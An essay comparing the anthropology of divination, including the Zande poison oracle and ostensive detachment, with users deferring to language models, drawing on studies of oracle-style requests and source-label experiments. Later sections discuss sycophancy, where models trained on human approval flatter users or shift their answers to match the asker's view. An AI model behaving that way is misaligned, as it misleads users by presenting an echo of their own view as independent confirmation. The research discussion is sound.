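# What the anthropology of divination predicts about deferring to language model answers

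## What divination is and how it can yield predictions about AI

Divination is a way of seeking information about something unknown through signs or messages that have no scientifically plausible link to the answer. Most societies in the historical and ethnographic record, and possibly all of them, have practiced it, for example by reading the stars, the flight of birds, the cracks in heated bones, or the fall of cards or shells. For more than a century, anthropologists have asked why people trust such procedures and what they do with the results. Their answers bear on how people use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write answers to typed requests. People now ask these models about their health, their work and their quarrels. Some defer to the model, meaning they adopt its answer in place of their own judgment without checking the reasons for it.

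The best-known case in anthropology is the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of central Africa. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied them in the late 1920s and described the oracle in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). A Zande man who wants to know whether a certain person has committed adultery takes a few small fowls to the edge of the cultivated land, away from the homesteads, for secrecy and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. An operator mixes a red powder made from a forest creeper with water and squeezes the liquid into a fowl's beak. The man tells the poison to kill the fowl if the suspect is guilty and spare it if he is innocent. The fowl usually goes into violent spasms, and it dies about as often as it recovers. Its death or survival is the answer, which a second fowl must then confirm. One of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, the Pitt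 Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, shows a man named Bandutua pouring the dose.

The poison in this scene is the oracle, the source or device that people consult for a verdict. The man with the question is the asker. Many traditions also have a diviner, a specialist who carries out the procedure and interprets its signs, but the Zande operator need not be a specialist, and another Pitt Rivers Museum photograph shows a boy in the role. Azande consulted the poison before a daughter's marriage, before a long journey and before building on a new site. A prince might ask it what the British district commissioner was going to do. When a prince ordered the consultation, the verdict had the force of law. Evans-Pritchard remarked that where a European would look for evidence or weigh probabilities, a Zande asked the poison and followed its verdict with confidence. A chemist who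 examined a sample in England found an alkaloid resembling strychnine, which explains why birds die but not why their deaths would depend on whether someone had committed adultery.

### Two definitions

*Divination* (Hong, 2025) gives a narrow definition and a broad one. In the narrow sense, divination is communication with the divine, in which a god, spirit or ancestor sends a message and a person receives or interprets it. This definition covers the priestess at Delphi but not palm reading, tarot or the *Yijing* (the Chinese Book of Changes), whose users need not believe that anyone is sending them a message. In the broad sense, divination is any cultural practice that is used to get information and has no plausible mechanism by current scientific standards. The broad sense is better suited to a comparison with machines because it does not require the asker to believe in a sender.

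Hong deliberately makes this distinction from an outside observer's point of view. Many people who practice divination do not divide the world into natural and supernatural, though dictionaries define the practice by its "supernatural" means. Evans-Pritchard insisted that the Azande saw witchcraft as an ordinary event.

Under the broad definition, whether a method counts as divination depends only on its mechanism, not its accuracy. Hong illustrates this with two ways of predicting a baby's sex. A numerological method popular in China computes the sex from the mother's age and the month of conception, and it counts as divination. Predicting the sex from the mother's food cravings does no better than chance, but Hong doesn't count it as divination because a biological link is at least conceivable.

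Asking a language model is not divination under this definition, because there is a plausible route from the facts to the answer. Text contains information about the world, and training puts some of it into the model. This route is better for a question like the boiling point of ethanol, which is widely documented, than for whether a particular marriage will last, about which text contains almost no information. Any likeness between models and oracles must therefore lie in how people treat them.

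### Why people consult oracles

People kept asking a fowl who had committed adultery, though it could not know. Many anthropologists have explained this by arguing that getting the facts right was never really the purpose. Victor Turner, who worked among the Ndembu of Zambia, saw divination as a way to bring hidden quarrels into the open, where customary procedures could deal with them. The diviners he described sensed the tensions among the relatives who consulted them and worked toward a finding that most could accept. George Park made a related point about choosing a house site, which can mean moving away from one's kin. When a diviner picks the site, the move looks less like a personal decision and gives less cause for a fight.

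Other scholars have stressed divination's role in political power. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, held that Zande chiefs owed much of their position to their control of the oracles, since relatives could avenge a death only through a chief's oracle. Rulers have also used signs more opportunistically. When a comet appeared in 44 BCE, shortly after Julius Caesar's murder, Octavian presented it as Caesar's soul rising to heaven and himself as the heir to divine favor.

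A third group of explanations concerns the individual. Bronislaw Malinowski thought that people turn to magic when they are afraid and their knowledge runs out, and many writers have likewise said that divination calms people. The classicist Peter Struck argues that Greek divination gave people a way to voice intuitions, things they already knew without knowing how. Espírito Santo (2019), in *Divination*, recounts Omar Khayyam Moore's explanation of why Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose their hunting grounds by reading animal shoulder blades. Moore proposed that this made their routes random, and so kept them from exhausting the places where they had done well before.

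The plain reading, which competes with all of these, is that people consult oracles because they want accurate information. Early anthropologists such as Edward Tylor and James Frazer took it for granted, most of their successors dropped it, and a few recent authors have revived it. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, accept that divination can legitimate rulers or calm nerves, but argue that many of these effects occur only if people have some faith in its accuracy. For example, farmers in late imperial China may have opposed foreign railways with the legal argument that the tracks would cut through "earth veins", which specialists located by geomancy. This argument was worth making because so many people accepted geomancy. Hong adds the case of the Yongzheng Emperor, whose enemies called him a usurper. When the muddy Yellow River ran unusually clear,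 he announced that his dead father was showing approval. Nobody knows whether he believed this, but the announcement could help him only if his subjects found it believable.

The argument is convincing wherever somebody has to be persuaded, but it is less complete for quarrels. Two people who toss a coin to decide who pays for dinner accept the result because neither of them controls it, not because they think it shows who should pay. An oracle might settle some disputes in the same way, even if nobody believes it is accurate. Moore's hunters would also have gained from their scattered routes whatever they believed, though it is hard to see why they would have followed the bones without trusting them.

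Comfort is a weaker general explanation for divination, because the Nuosu, the largest branch of the Yi people of southwest China, behave in ways that people seeking only reassurance probably would not. Hong and Henrich describe this behavior in *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, drawing on fieldwork from 2019 to 2022. Many of their Nuosu friends were reluctant to see a diviner because they feared a bad diagnosis. Some market diviners volunteer the age at which the asker will die, and askers who suspect a diviner of softening the news tell him to hide nothing.

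In *Truth beyond doubt*, Martin Holbraad, an anthropologist of Ifá divination in Cuba, starts from practitioners' claim that nobody can doubt the truths their oracles issue. If truth means a match between a statement and the world, the claim is absurd, and Holbraad prefers to revise the notion of truth rather than call the practitioners absurd. He treats truth in Ifá as an event in the consultation that changes the asker's situation. Matthews's *Reduction, generation, and truth*, by contrast, treats divination as a technique for gaining information. Holbraad replied, in words that Hong quotes, that as such a technique it would be "an astonishingly bad one".

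European doctors bled their patients for centuries in the sincere hope of curing them, so the fact that a method is bad does not show that its users want something else from it. The Cuban evidence is harder to set aside, because it makes little sense to ask how people react to an oracle's errors if they believe it cannot err. Predictions about error therefore have to come from places where askers expect some verdicts to be false.

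### What villagers in southwest China say about accuracy

Hong and Henrich report four months of research among the Wa of Yunnan and the Yi of Sichuan, farming peoples who can reach a hospital but still consult diviners, mostly about illness. In interviews with 76 villagers, 96 percent said that some diviners are better than others. All 16 people who gave a view on consulting several diviners compared it to seeing several doctors.

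The researchers also asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination and magic work. The average answer was 64 percent, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Of the group, 83 percent answered above 50 percent, and 9 percent said divination and magic never work. The most common answer was about 75 percent. Age, sex and schooling made no visible difference.

These figures are uncertain. The question covered both divination and magic with one Chinese word, *mixin*, which usually means superstition. The interviewer was a Han Chinese visitor from the United States, and Hong and Henrich suspect that his identity, and being asked at all, made people sound more skeptical than they were. The sample is also small and comes from one region, so it cannot refute Holbraad's claims about Havana.

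Still, people who rank diviners and estimate their success rates are treating accuracy as a matter of degree. They keep consulting diviners even though, by their own average estimate, roughly one attempt in three fails. Villagers defend this by pointing out that doctors also get diagnoses wrong. Many users of language models probably also care about accuracy, know that the source is fallible and consult it anyway.

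### From a mechanism to a prediction

Writers have already compared AI with oracles. Hong notes that some scholars call algorithmic prediction "divination" as a reproach. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, likens ChatGPT to a correctly performed mechanical divination because it always answers with complete conviction. But a comparison of this kind fits anything people might do next, so no observation could show it to be wrong.

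A mechanism is more useful. A researcher can identify the condition that makes it work in divination, ask whether language models meet that condition, and say what result would count against the prediction. Hong describes a villager who sees her neighbors consult a diviner, infers that they believe in him, and concludes that he is probably good. This inference requires that people can see one another's consultations. It is stronger when consultations are expensive, since few people would spend heavily on an adviser they doubted. Language models partly meet the condition, because office workers can see colleagues openly using one, but that use costs the colleagues little. The mechanism therefore predicts that people will trust a model more after seeing colleagues rely on it, even if they have learned nothing about how often it is right. An experiment in which trust rose only after people saw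 the model's accuracy score would count against this prediction. The same method can be applied to what the anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls ostensive detachment, a visible sign that the diviner is not the author of the verdict.

People who have had a language model repair a program or explain a blood test may object that the parallel with divination fails. The model has a great deal of information about programs and blood tests and is often right, whereas the oracle's fowl has no information about adultery. On this view, deferring to the model can be as reasonable as deferring to a physician, and an anthropologist who explains that deference by the psychology of oracles is wrong to treat it as credulity.

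The objection is correct about accuracy, and it limits what divination can teach. The comparison with the Zande case concerns trust, specifically what people do after a wrong answer, whether they notice that somebody stands to gain from it, and whom they blame when they act on it and come to harm. It does not show that language models are useless or that people should stop consulting them. The same questions about trust arise for accurate sources. If a source is right nine times in ten, its users still have to deal with the wrong answer, and they may deal with it badly because the other nine were right.

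The accuracy of language models makes these predictions harder to test. A fowl's death carries no information about adultery, so trust in the poison must rest on something other than accuracy, which an ethnographer can look for. Trust in a model may rest on its record, the way its answers look, or both. A fair test therefore has to hold accuracy constant while varying the feature in question, or use only wrong answers. The study of oracles would add nothing if trust in models rose and fell with their accuracy, subject by subject, and did not depend on who seemed to have written an answer or who would take the blame for it, because ordinary learning from experience would then explain the deference.

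Several other differences between divination and language models affect the predictions. The most obvious is cost, though consulting a diviner can also be cheap. Among the Nuosu, some diviners read the bubbles around an egg yolk in a bowl of water. According to Hong and Henrich, this usually takes under ten minutes and is free in the villages, while market diviners charge two or three dollars. The larger expense comes afterward, because the diviner may prescribe the sacrifice of a sheep or goat worth up to 500 dollars. Asking a language model is cheap, and the user can usually ignore the answer at no cost. A language model can also be available all day. Evans-Pritchard thought that many Azande would have liked to consult an oracle at every step of their lives if they had the time and opportunity, and older men carried a small wooden one to settle doubts on the spot.

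Privacy matters when an oracle's effect depends on other people knowing the verdict. Azande sought seclusion, but the oracle's operator still heard the question, whereas a person alone with a model usually has no witness. A model's answers are also more specific than those of most oracles. The poison could only kill or spare the fowl, and Delphi told King Croesus that a great empire would fall without naming the empire, while a model can give a page of details. Hong reports that Nuosu askers admire precise diviners and complain about vague ones. But precise claims are easier to prove wrong, so specific answers could speed up both the gain and the loss of trust. A model also composes its answer from the asker's own words. In this respect it is more like a diviner who listens to the asker and watches for a reaction than like the poison oracle, which could not use the asker's words.

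## Why an answer is more credible when nobody seems to have written it

If a man falls ill and his brother blames a neighbor's witchcraft, the relatives may wonder whether the brother owes her money or wants her field. If someone instead gives poison to a fowl, asks whether she is guilty, and takes the fowl's death as a yes, the relatives hear the same accusation without an obvious accuser. In *Why divination?*, Boyer (2020) uses this difference to explain why divination persuades people.

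The argument starts from ordinary conversation, where people are more careful with a speaker who stands to gain from being believed. Divination adds ostensive detachment, which works only if people can see that the verdict is not the diviner's own. An honest diviner who announced an opinion might be impartial, but the audience would have no sign of it, whereas they can watch a lot being drawn, a bird dying or a diviner in a trance. Listeners then assume, without having to think it through, that the verdict is less likely than other statements to reflect anyone's intentions or interests.

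This advantage depends on what other sources are available. An oracle can benefit from it without a good track record if the alternatives are relatives, rivals and gossips whose motives everyone knows. Boyer expects it to matter most when a finding will hurt some people more than others, as when a small community must decide who caused a misfortune. By the same reasoning, it should matter less for a question about tomorrow's weather, where nobody gains from a false answer.

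Detachment removes a reason to doubt a verdict, but it gives no reason to think that the source knows the answer. A tossed coin has no interests, yet few people would use one to identify a thief. According to Hong, people's reason to think that a source knows the answer comes from their broader beliefs about the world. Someone who believes that spirits see what humans cannot, or that every part of the universe affects every other, already finds it plausible that a bird's death could carry information. Detachment then reduces the worry that somebody has tampered with the message.

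### How diviners keep themselves out of the verdict

A randomizing device is the plainest way to get an answer that nobody seems to have written. In Taiwan, people put questions to a god by throwing *poe*, a pair of blocks that behave much like tossed coins, so nobody present can choose how they land. Many other methods need a person to interpret the sign, and that person could add their own opinion. According to Hong, Plato preferred divination in which a god speaks directly through someone, because he thought interpreters were prone to error.

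Basket diviners in northwest Zambia interpret signs and also receive messages from a spirit. They shake a basket of small symbolic objects, feel a pain in the heart that they attribute to an ancestor, and put the arrangement of the objects into words. Silva (2016) writes that a successful séance should yield truthful knowledge free of human bias and personal opinion, and that the diviner bears the most responsibility for this. Diviners must keep taboos, such as not eating cassava leaves cooked with plant ashes, or they will miss the truth. These rules suggest that diviners have to work at detachment and can lose it.

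Askers can also find a detached diviner by traveling. Hong reports that people in eastern and southern Africa often seek out diviners who do not know them, and that the Chagga-Rombo of Kilimanjaro prefer diviners from other villages. A stranger has no side in a local quarrel. But traveling also helps askers test a diviner's skill. The Gisu of Uganda go to distant diviners who have not heard the gossip about their case, so when such a diviner gets a detail right, the asker can credit skill rather than local knowledge. This weakens the custom as evidence for Boyer, because people would travel even if they only wanted to test a diviner's ability.

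Mercier and Boyer (2021), in *Truth-making institutions*, extend the argument to other procedures by which a society settles on an official version of events. They base it on epistemic vigilance, the mental processes people use to judge the quality of what others tell them. Ordeals fit the argument well. Medieval Europeans, the Ainu of Japan and dozens of African societies tested accused people with hot iron. The state of the burn determined the verdict, so it didn't seem to come from a judge.

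An oath fits less neatly, because the person who swears it is an interested party and everyone knows it. But the oath adds a penalty, since a god may punish a liar, and this gives hearers some reason to believe the speaker despite the motive to lie. A suspect statement can therefore become more credible in at least two ways, by removing the speaker from it or by exposing the speaker to punishment for lying. The first applies to language models much more readily than the second.

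Mercier and Boyer also apply their account to judicial torture, rules of evidence and trial by jury in large societies. They add that people use all these institutions to serve their own interests by shaping what everyone accepts as known. A procedure is especially useful to people who can influence it when it seems to belong to nobody.

### Statements with no speaker

Many theories hold that a statement's meaning comes from what its speaker intended. The linguist John Du Bois challenged this view in *Meaning without Intention* (1987) with the example of divination, in which a fall of shells can yield a meaningful verdict that nobody intended. He used the term "apersonality", coined earlier in the study of divination. The CASTAC post borrows it from him and applies it to algorithms, which people defend by saying that the numbers don't lie.

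West African diviners who work with cowrie shells seem untroubled that the message has no clear speaker. *Shells That Speak* (Graw 2024) reports that they rarely explain how the shells are the source of the message or what shows itself in them. Specialists in geomancy, who read figures marked on paper, may explain the source with a story in which the angel Jibrīl (Gabriel) discovered the technique and brought it to people. They regularly treat this story as a sufficient explanation, without necessarily meaning that Jibrīl, God or anyone else is speaking in a given consultation.

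In some consultations, authorship seems to be shared rather than absent. Gaenszle analyzes a shaman's performance among the Mewahang Rai of eastern Nepal and finds that the meaning of the utterances comes from more than one participant's intention. He cites the philosopher Marina Sbisà, who objects that theories centered on the speaker leave no room for people to negotiate what an utterance does.

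Credibility also depends on what replaces the diviner as the source of the answer. Matthews, in *Comparative Perspectives on Divination and Ontology*, separates systems that attribute results to an agent, such as a god or spirit, from systems that treat them as calculations based on fixed principles. An agent may lie, so people who no longer suspect the diviner can suspect the agent instead. A calculation may contain a mistake, but it has no motive to deceive. If this carries over to language models, people who see a model as a calculator should trust it more than people who see it as a companion.

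### What the mechanism predicts for language models

Because a model seems to have no stake in its answers, the anthropology of divination predicts that people will ask it for more judgments and decisions than they ask of another person, and that they will trust a given answer more when they think a model produced it. The second prediction is wrong if people trust identical advice no more when it is labeled as coming from an AI than when it is labeled as coming from a person. If the apparent lack of a stake is the reason for the trust, the AI label should also increase trust most when the human adviser has something to gain.

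Language models only partly meet the condition. Users see no one choosing the words, and earlier research has found that people expect AI to be more objective than humans. But the output is fluent prose, often in the first person, and looks much more like something a person wrote than the dead fowl in a divination does. Users also have to assume that nobody steered the result, because they see no demonstration of it.

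### What people ask language models to decide

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the first part of the prediction in *LLMs as Oracles*. They study "subjective personal questions", which involve the asker's preferences, values or relationships and have no agreed correct answer. They sort these questions by the asker's goal and by whether the model is meant to supply the result or material for the asker's own thinking. This produces four oracle-style roles, each paired with an alternative.

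| What the asker wants to do | Oracle-style role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understand oneself or others | Interpreter: says what a friend's text message means | Contextualizer: lists several ways to read the message |
| Judge what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what could make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choose an action | Decision-maker: picks the asker's fitness goals | Strategist: suggests ways to find suitable goals |
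| Express something to others | Ghost-writer: composes a love letter | Editor: tightens a letter the asker has drafted |

The typology leaves out factual questions, fiction, translation and business writing. It also leaves out messages in which people only describe their feelings, though some of these people may be hoping for advice.

The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign the roles, and two human annotators checked its labels on 219 messages. Each agreed with the model on just under three quarters of them, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. Agreement was weaker for the Interpreter role, where one annotator accepted 9 of Gemini's 30 labels and the other accepted 14.

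The public data come from WildChat and ThoughtTrace. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and the team kept 60,376 of its English prompts that had some personal element. ThoughtTrace, gathered in 2026, adds 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. Only 18 percent of the first set and 38 percent of the second fell into any of the eight roles. Among those prompts, more than 90 percent of the requests about beliefs (interpretation and moral judgment) were oracle-style. Requests about actions split much more evenly, with 44 to 45 percent oracle-style when people were choosing what to do and 52 to 56 percent when they wanted help with writing.

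The 90 percent figure probably reflects how people phrase questions in English as much as it reflects deference. A woman who wonders whether she was unreasonable will normally ask "Was I unreasonable?", and she might ask a friend the same way even if she expects to argue about the answer. Very few people would ask the friend for a list of perspectives. Cheng and colleagues classified what people typed and did not observe whether they adopted the answers, so an oracle-style request shows only an opportunity for deference.

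To study a longer period, the team built a tool that analyzed participants' own chat histories and shared only the resulting labels. Of 932 people who started a screening survey, 139 qualified as regular personal users of ChatGPT or Claude, and 52 completed the study. Those 52 donated labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, of which 30,645 were subjective personal requests.

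A simple average over time would be misleading here, since the earliest three months contain 82 messages from three people and the latest contain 23,714 from all 52. The main analysis therefore compares each person with himself or herself:

log odds of an oracle-style request = αᵢ + βt

Here αᵢ is a separate baseline for person i, t is time in years, and β is the yearly change that the donors share. The estimate of e^β is 1.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.63. At that rate, a person who phrased half of these requests in oracle style one year would phrase about 58 percent that way the next. Requests for an Interpreter or a Decision-maker grew, while requests for a Strategist declined.

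Oracle-style requests stayed roughly flat within persons as a share of all messages, including code and factual questions, partly because people asked for much less ghost-writing. Without the writing roles, this share rose too. The number of oracle-style requests more than doubled each year, but so did the donors' total number of messages. In WildChat, which covers only 14 months, the oracle-style share of personal requests showed no significant trend unless the writing roles were left out.

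None of this shows that detachment is the cause. Models became much better over those four years, and people who got good help with a spreadsheet may have gone on to ask about their marriage. When donors chose from a list of reasons for taking personal questions to AI, 81 percent picked its constant availability and 65 percent picked its being faster or easier than asking a person. The third most common reason, at 58 percent, was that AI feels less judgmental than a person. That is the closest to detachment, but it concerns the asker's embarrassment more than any bias in the answer.

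### Donors did not know how often they did it

Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. When an oracle-style role was among a person's three most common, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the other roles. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second and Decision-maker third, but Decision-maker was the most common role and Deliberator the second least common.

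The donors may have understood the roles differently from how the classifier applied them. But Cheng and colleagues described each role in everyday words, and 92 percent of donors later agreed that the report on them was accurate. About two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another asked whether they were giving away their autonomy to ChatGPT. Nineteen said they meant to make fewer such requests, but nobody checked whether they did.

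The tool's wording may have encouraged some of this regret. It described oracle-style use as "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to see most of their use given the first label. When asked how an AI system should answer personal questions, 24 donors wanted equal amounts of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned toward being told what to do.

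If people do underestimate this use, surveys that ask how much they rely on AI will understate it. The finding also fits Boyer's account of trust, in which listeners respond to detachment without deciding to, but habit could explain it equally well.

### The same models under two labels

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to a test. The researchers registered their plan in advance, then had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to contact a lost friend or ask for a raise. They told 266 participants that their partner was an AI and the other 254 that it was another participant. In fact everyone talked to a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). For the second group, the model posed as a person and replied after realistic delays.

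Oracle-style messages made up 20.0 percent of those sent to the partner labeled AI and 11.1 percent of those sent to the partner labeled human. About 65 percent of people with the AI-labeled partner sent at least one such message, compared with 51 percent of people with the human-labeled partner. Most of the difference came from people asking the partner to decide for them.

The replies may have differed as well as the label, though. A model told to pass for an ordinary person writes differently from one that answers as itself, and its replies may have drawn fewer requests for a decision whatever the participant believed. Cheng and colleagues point this out and try to reduce the problem by analyzing only each participant's second message, which follows a single reply. (They could not use the first message, which participants wrote before learning who the partner was and which over 90 percent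 sent unchanged.) The gap remained, at 16.9 against 7.9 percent, but one reply is enough to set the tone of a conversation. A cleaner design would send the same replies under both labels.

Detachment also does not easily explain the gap between the two partners. The supposed human was an anonymous stranger from the same online platform, who had no more to gain than a machine from whether the participant asked for a raise. If people asked for a verdict because their partner had no stake in the outcome, they should have treated the two partners nearly alike. The gap is easier to explain by manners, since it is odd to ask a stranger to make one's decisions, or by the belief that an AI knows more than a random participant.

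The results on trust fit this reading. Participants rated the two partners about equally trustworthy, with averages of 5.56 and 5.68, and their leanings on the decision shifted by about the same amount in both groups. Those who sent at least one oracle-style message shifted more than those who sent none, but people who change their minds more readily may also be more likely to ask for a verdict. So the experiment gives some evidence, subject to the confound, that people ask more of a model, but no evidence that they trust it more.

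The evidence also counts against the idea that people defer to models as they would to a calculation. Before the conversation, participants in the AI group wrote down a metaphor for AI, and a language model scored each one for warmth. Participants whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55 percent higher odds of sending at least one oracle-style message. This is a correlation among people who all had the same label. Still, if a cold, impersonal image of the machine invited requests for judgment, colder metaphors should have gone with higher odds.

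### When the model stops giving verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also reanalyzed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one. The differences are small, and the three groups did not diverge over the three weeks. But the balanced chatbot, which looked most impartial, received the smallest share of these requests, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on impartiality. The other two chatbots also offered more interpretations and decisions of their own, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that such answers may lead people to make more oracle-style requests.

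The simplest method tested for getting models to give fewer verdicts was to add a sentence to the prompt about the user's goal. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, and more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. A vaguer instruction to consider the user's long-term goals made no significant difference. When the models had to guess the goal themselves, three leading commercial models picked "fast answer" for 47 to 58 percent of requests, while four smaller models with downloadable weights picked it for at most 8 percent.

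The other method was to train the four smaller models further with direct preference optimization. Each model saw pairs of answers and learned to favor the one that left the judgment to the user over the one that gave a verdict. This reduced verdicts about as much as prompting did.

Both methods had a drawback. The models that reduced their verdicts most also scored lowest with an automated judge of answer quality, partly because they asked clarifying questions where the judge scored immediate help higher. The team also showed 198 people pairs of answers, one with a verdict and one without. Those who simply picked the answer they preferred leaned toward verdicts, choosing the answer without one 46 percent of the time. Those who imagined that they wanted to reason for themselves chose it 53 percent of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split. A company that trains its models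 on users' immediate preferences therefore has little reason to make them stop giving verdicts. The team measured only the answers, so it is unknown whether people would ask for fewer verdicts if the models stopped giving them.

### When only the label changes

The best way to test the claim about trust is to show people the same text with different authors' names on it. The label can matter a great deal, because readers often cannot tell from the prose alone that a machine wrote it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) selected the most human-sounding pieces from a large set of relationship advice. On a scale where 5 meant definitely written by a human, the 50 chosen texts by GPT-4 averaged 4.40.

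The label experiments mostly go against the prediction. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how much they trusted a commenter under five descriptions of the source. Average trust was highest for the human label (3.69), followed by the two labels that combined a human and an AI (3.39 and 3.06, depending on which came first) and then the AI label (2.93). It was lowest when no source was stated (2.83), though the margin of error overlaps with the AI figure.

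That last result bears on Boyer's argument, because a comment with no stated source gained no credibility from its apparent lack of an author. Ostensive detachment requires people to see that the author is missing for a reason, as they do when lots fall from a bag. Readers of an unsigned comment can assume that someone with the usual motives wrote it and didn't give a name.

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated advice in the style of a certified financial planner above advice in the style of an AI assistant on most measures, even though a human adviser may earn money from what he recommends, which should favor the AI. The experiment, with 285 participants, kept the facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation constant. It varied the style (AI assistant, planner or online forum) and, separately, whether the source label was correct,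 wrong or missing. The planner's style scored higher than the AI's on 9 of 10 measures, by between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations. It still scored higher on 8 of 10 when there was no label, so much of its advantage came from the writing itself. The label made the most difference to advice in the AI style.

People's explanations are more divided. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports 426 written answers to three survey questions. One respondent said that an AI label made them trust the information less and read it more critically than if it came from a human professional. Others saw no difference in reliability, and some trusted AI more. Those who trusted it less mentioned its lack of empathy and accountability.

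Having something to lose can also make an adviser more credible. A doctor could lose a license and a reputation, and some patients take that as a reason to believe what the doctor says, much as listeners may believe a man who has sworn before a god. Having no stake in the matter makes an adviser more credible to people who mainly fear being cheated, such as a Zande man who suspects his neighbors. It counts against the adviser when people mainly fear carelessness, as someone reading about chest pain on a screen may well do.

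These experiments cover only a few topics. In each of them, the human label suggests a possible motive, but also expertise, warmth or a shared experience of life, any of which could outweigh a real benefit from detachment. The experiments show that believing a machine wrote an answer doesn't always make people trust it more, but they don't settle whether people trust a machine more when the human alternative has an obvious interest in the outcome.

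### The model's owner

Unlike a fowl used in divination, a language model is made by a company that chooses what it learns from, trains it to answer in certain ways and earns money when people use it. The company rarely cares whether a particular user should forgive her sister, so the model's answer to that question may be as impartial as it looks. But the company does want her to come back, and a sycophantic model, which tends to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate, could serve that interest without favoring anyone in the family.

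The owner of a model can also influence answers on a larger scale than a diviner can. A diviner who wanted to rig the lots would have to do it at each consultation, in front of people who might notice. A change in training affects every later answer, and each user sees only their own. Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people take personal questions to the same few systems, their providers gain disproportionate influence over people's values and judgments.

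If detachment supports trust in models, trust should fall when this interest becomes visible. The label experiments do not test this, because they varied the supposed writer of a text but not what the writer stood to gain. A direct test would give everyone the same recommendation to buy an insurance policy. Some participants would believe it came from a model and others that it came from a human adviser, and half of each group would learn that the source earns a commission on the sale. If Boyer's argument is right, learning of the commission will reduce trust in both sources, and people will trust a model with no known commission more than a human who has one. If participants who learned of the commission trusted the model as much as those who did not, their trust could not have depended on its apparent lack of interests.

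## How the asker shapes the answer

A model's owner may shape its answers unnoticed, and so may the person asking. Diviners' clients can do the same. Hong retells a case that the anthropologist Suzette Heald recorded among the Gisu of Uganda. A sick schoolboy named Charles went with his brother to a diviner, Juma, who consulted a page of writing and the Koran and suggested that ancestral powers had sent the illness. Neither brother reacted. Juma then suggested ancestral ghosts, and asked whether Charles dreamt of them or felt weak in the joints. Charles said no. Next, Juma suggested that a woman Charles was related to as "mother" might have bewitched him, and listed some common Gisu women's names. Charles rejected every one, and the session had apparently failed.

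Charles later admitted that he suspected witchcraft himself and that one of the names was a real possibility. He had kept quiet because he wanted Juma to tell him. This was sensible, because a diviner who goes through enough causes while watching the client's face will eventually reach the client's own theory. If Charles had nodded at the right name, the divination would have confirmed his suspicion without adding anything to it. But silence protected him only partly. Heald writes that a diagnosis had to be plausible, and that it was usually plausible because it confirmed what the asker already suspected. An asker who hides his theory but accepts the first diviner to name it is still choosing the verdict based on that theory.

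In Bunyoro, a kingdom in western Uganda, askers revealed their views more freely. The anthropologist John Beattie reported that a diviner looking for a sorcerer might say that his shells confirmed the client's suggestion. Or he might describe the culprit as "a tall dark man living to the north", and the client would take this to mean the person he already suspected.

### Cues, vague wording and repetition

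Juma was looking for cues, such as a nod or an admission. Ndembu diviners, who sensed the tensions among a client's relatives, also relied on cues. The Bunyoro diviner didn't need cues if his wording was vague enough for the client to fill in the name. Askers can also have their own view confirmed by repeating a consultation until the answer suits them.

Hong notes that Taiwanese askers typically need three positive throws of the *poe* blocks in a row before they treat an answer as confirmed. If each throw is like a coin toss, three throws will all be positive one time in eight. Someone who instead throws until a yes comes up will get one within five throws 31 times out of 32. Without a rule fixed in advance, the asker can determine the answer by choosing when to stop, even if the blocks are fair. Consulting several diviners gives askers the same freedom. Clients in many African traditions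 do this, and Hong finds many records of people seeking a second opinion, sometimes because a treatment failed and sometimes just for confirmation.

Vague wording is effective partly because of the Barnum effect: people tend to accept a vague or trivial description of their personality if they think a systematic procedure produced it specially for them. In the classic experiment, published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later he gave each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. One was that the student had a great need for other people to like and admire them. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well the sketch described them at about 4.3 on average.

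The statements are true of most people, so the students were right that the statements described them, but they mistakenly took the fit as a sign that the test worked. The Bunyoro client makes a similar mistake with worse consequences, since he ends up with an accusation against a particular neighbor. A language model composes its answer from the asker's own words, so the answer can fit without being as vague. It may seem perceptive because it is so specific, even though the asker supplied the specifics.

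### The prediction, and why training might make it true

If language models work like these diviners, a model's answer about the same facts will change to match the asker's existing view, and the asker will mistake that answer for independent confirmation and become more certain. The prediction fails if a model gives the same judgment to two people who describe the same facts with opposite leanings, or if people become no more certain of views that a model echoes.

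The way companies train models gives a reason to expect the first part. They train them partly on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives each possible answer a score, called a reward. The company then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. In the usual account, which *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarizes, the people comparing answers may favor those that agree with them, so the training produces sycophancy.

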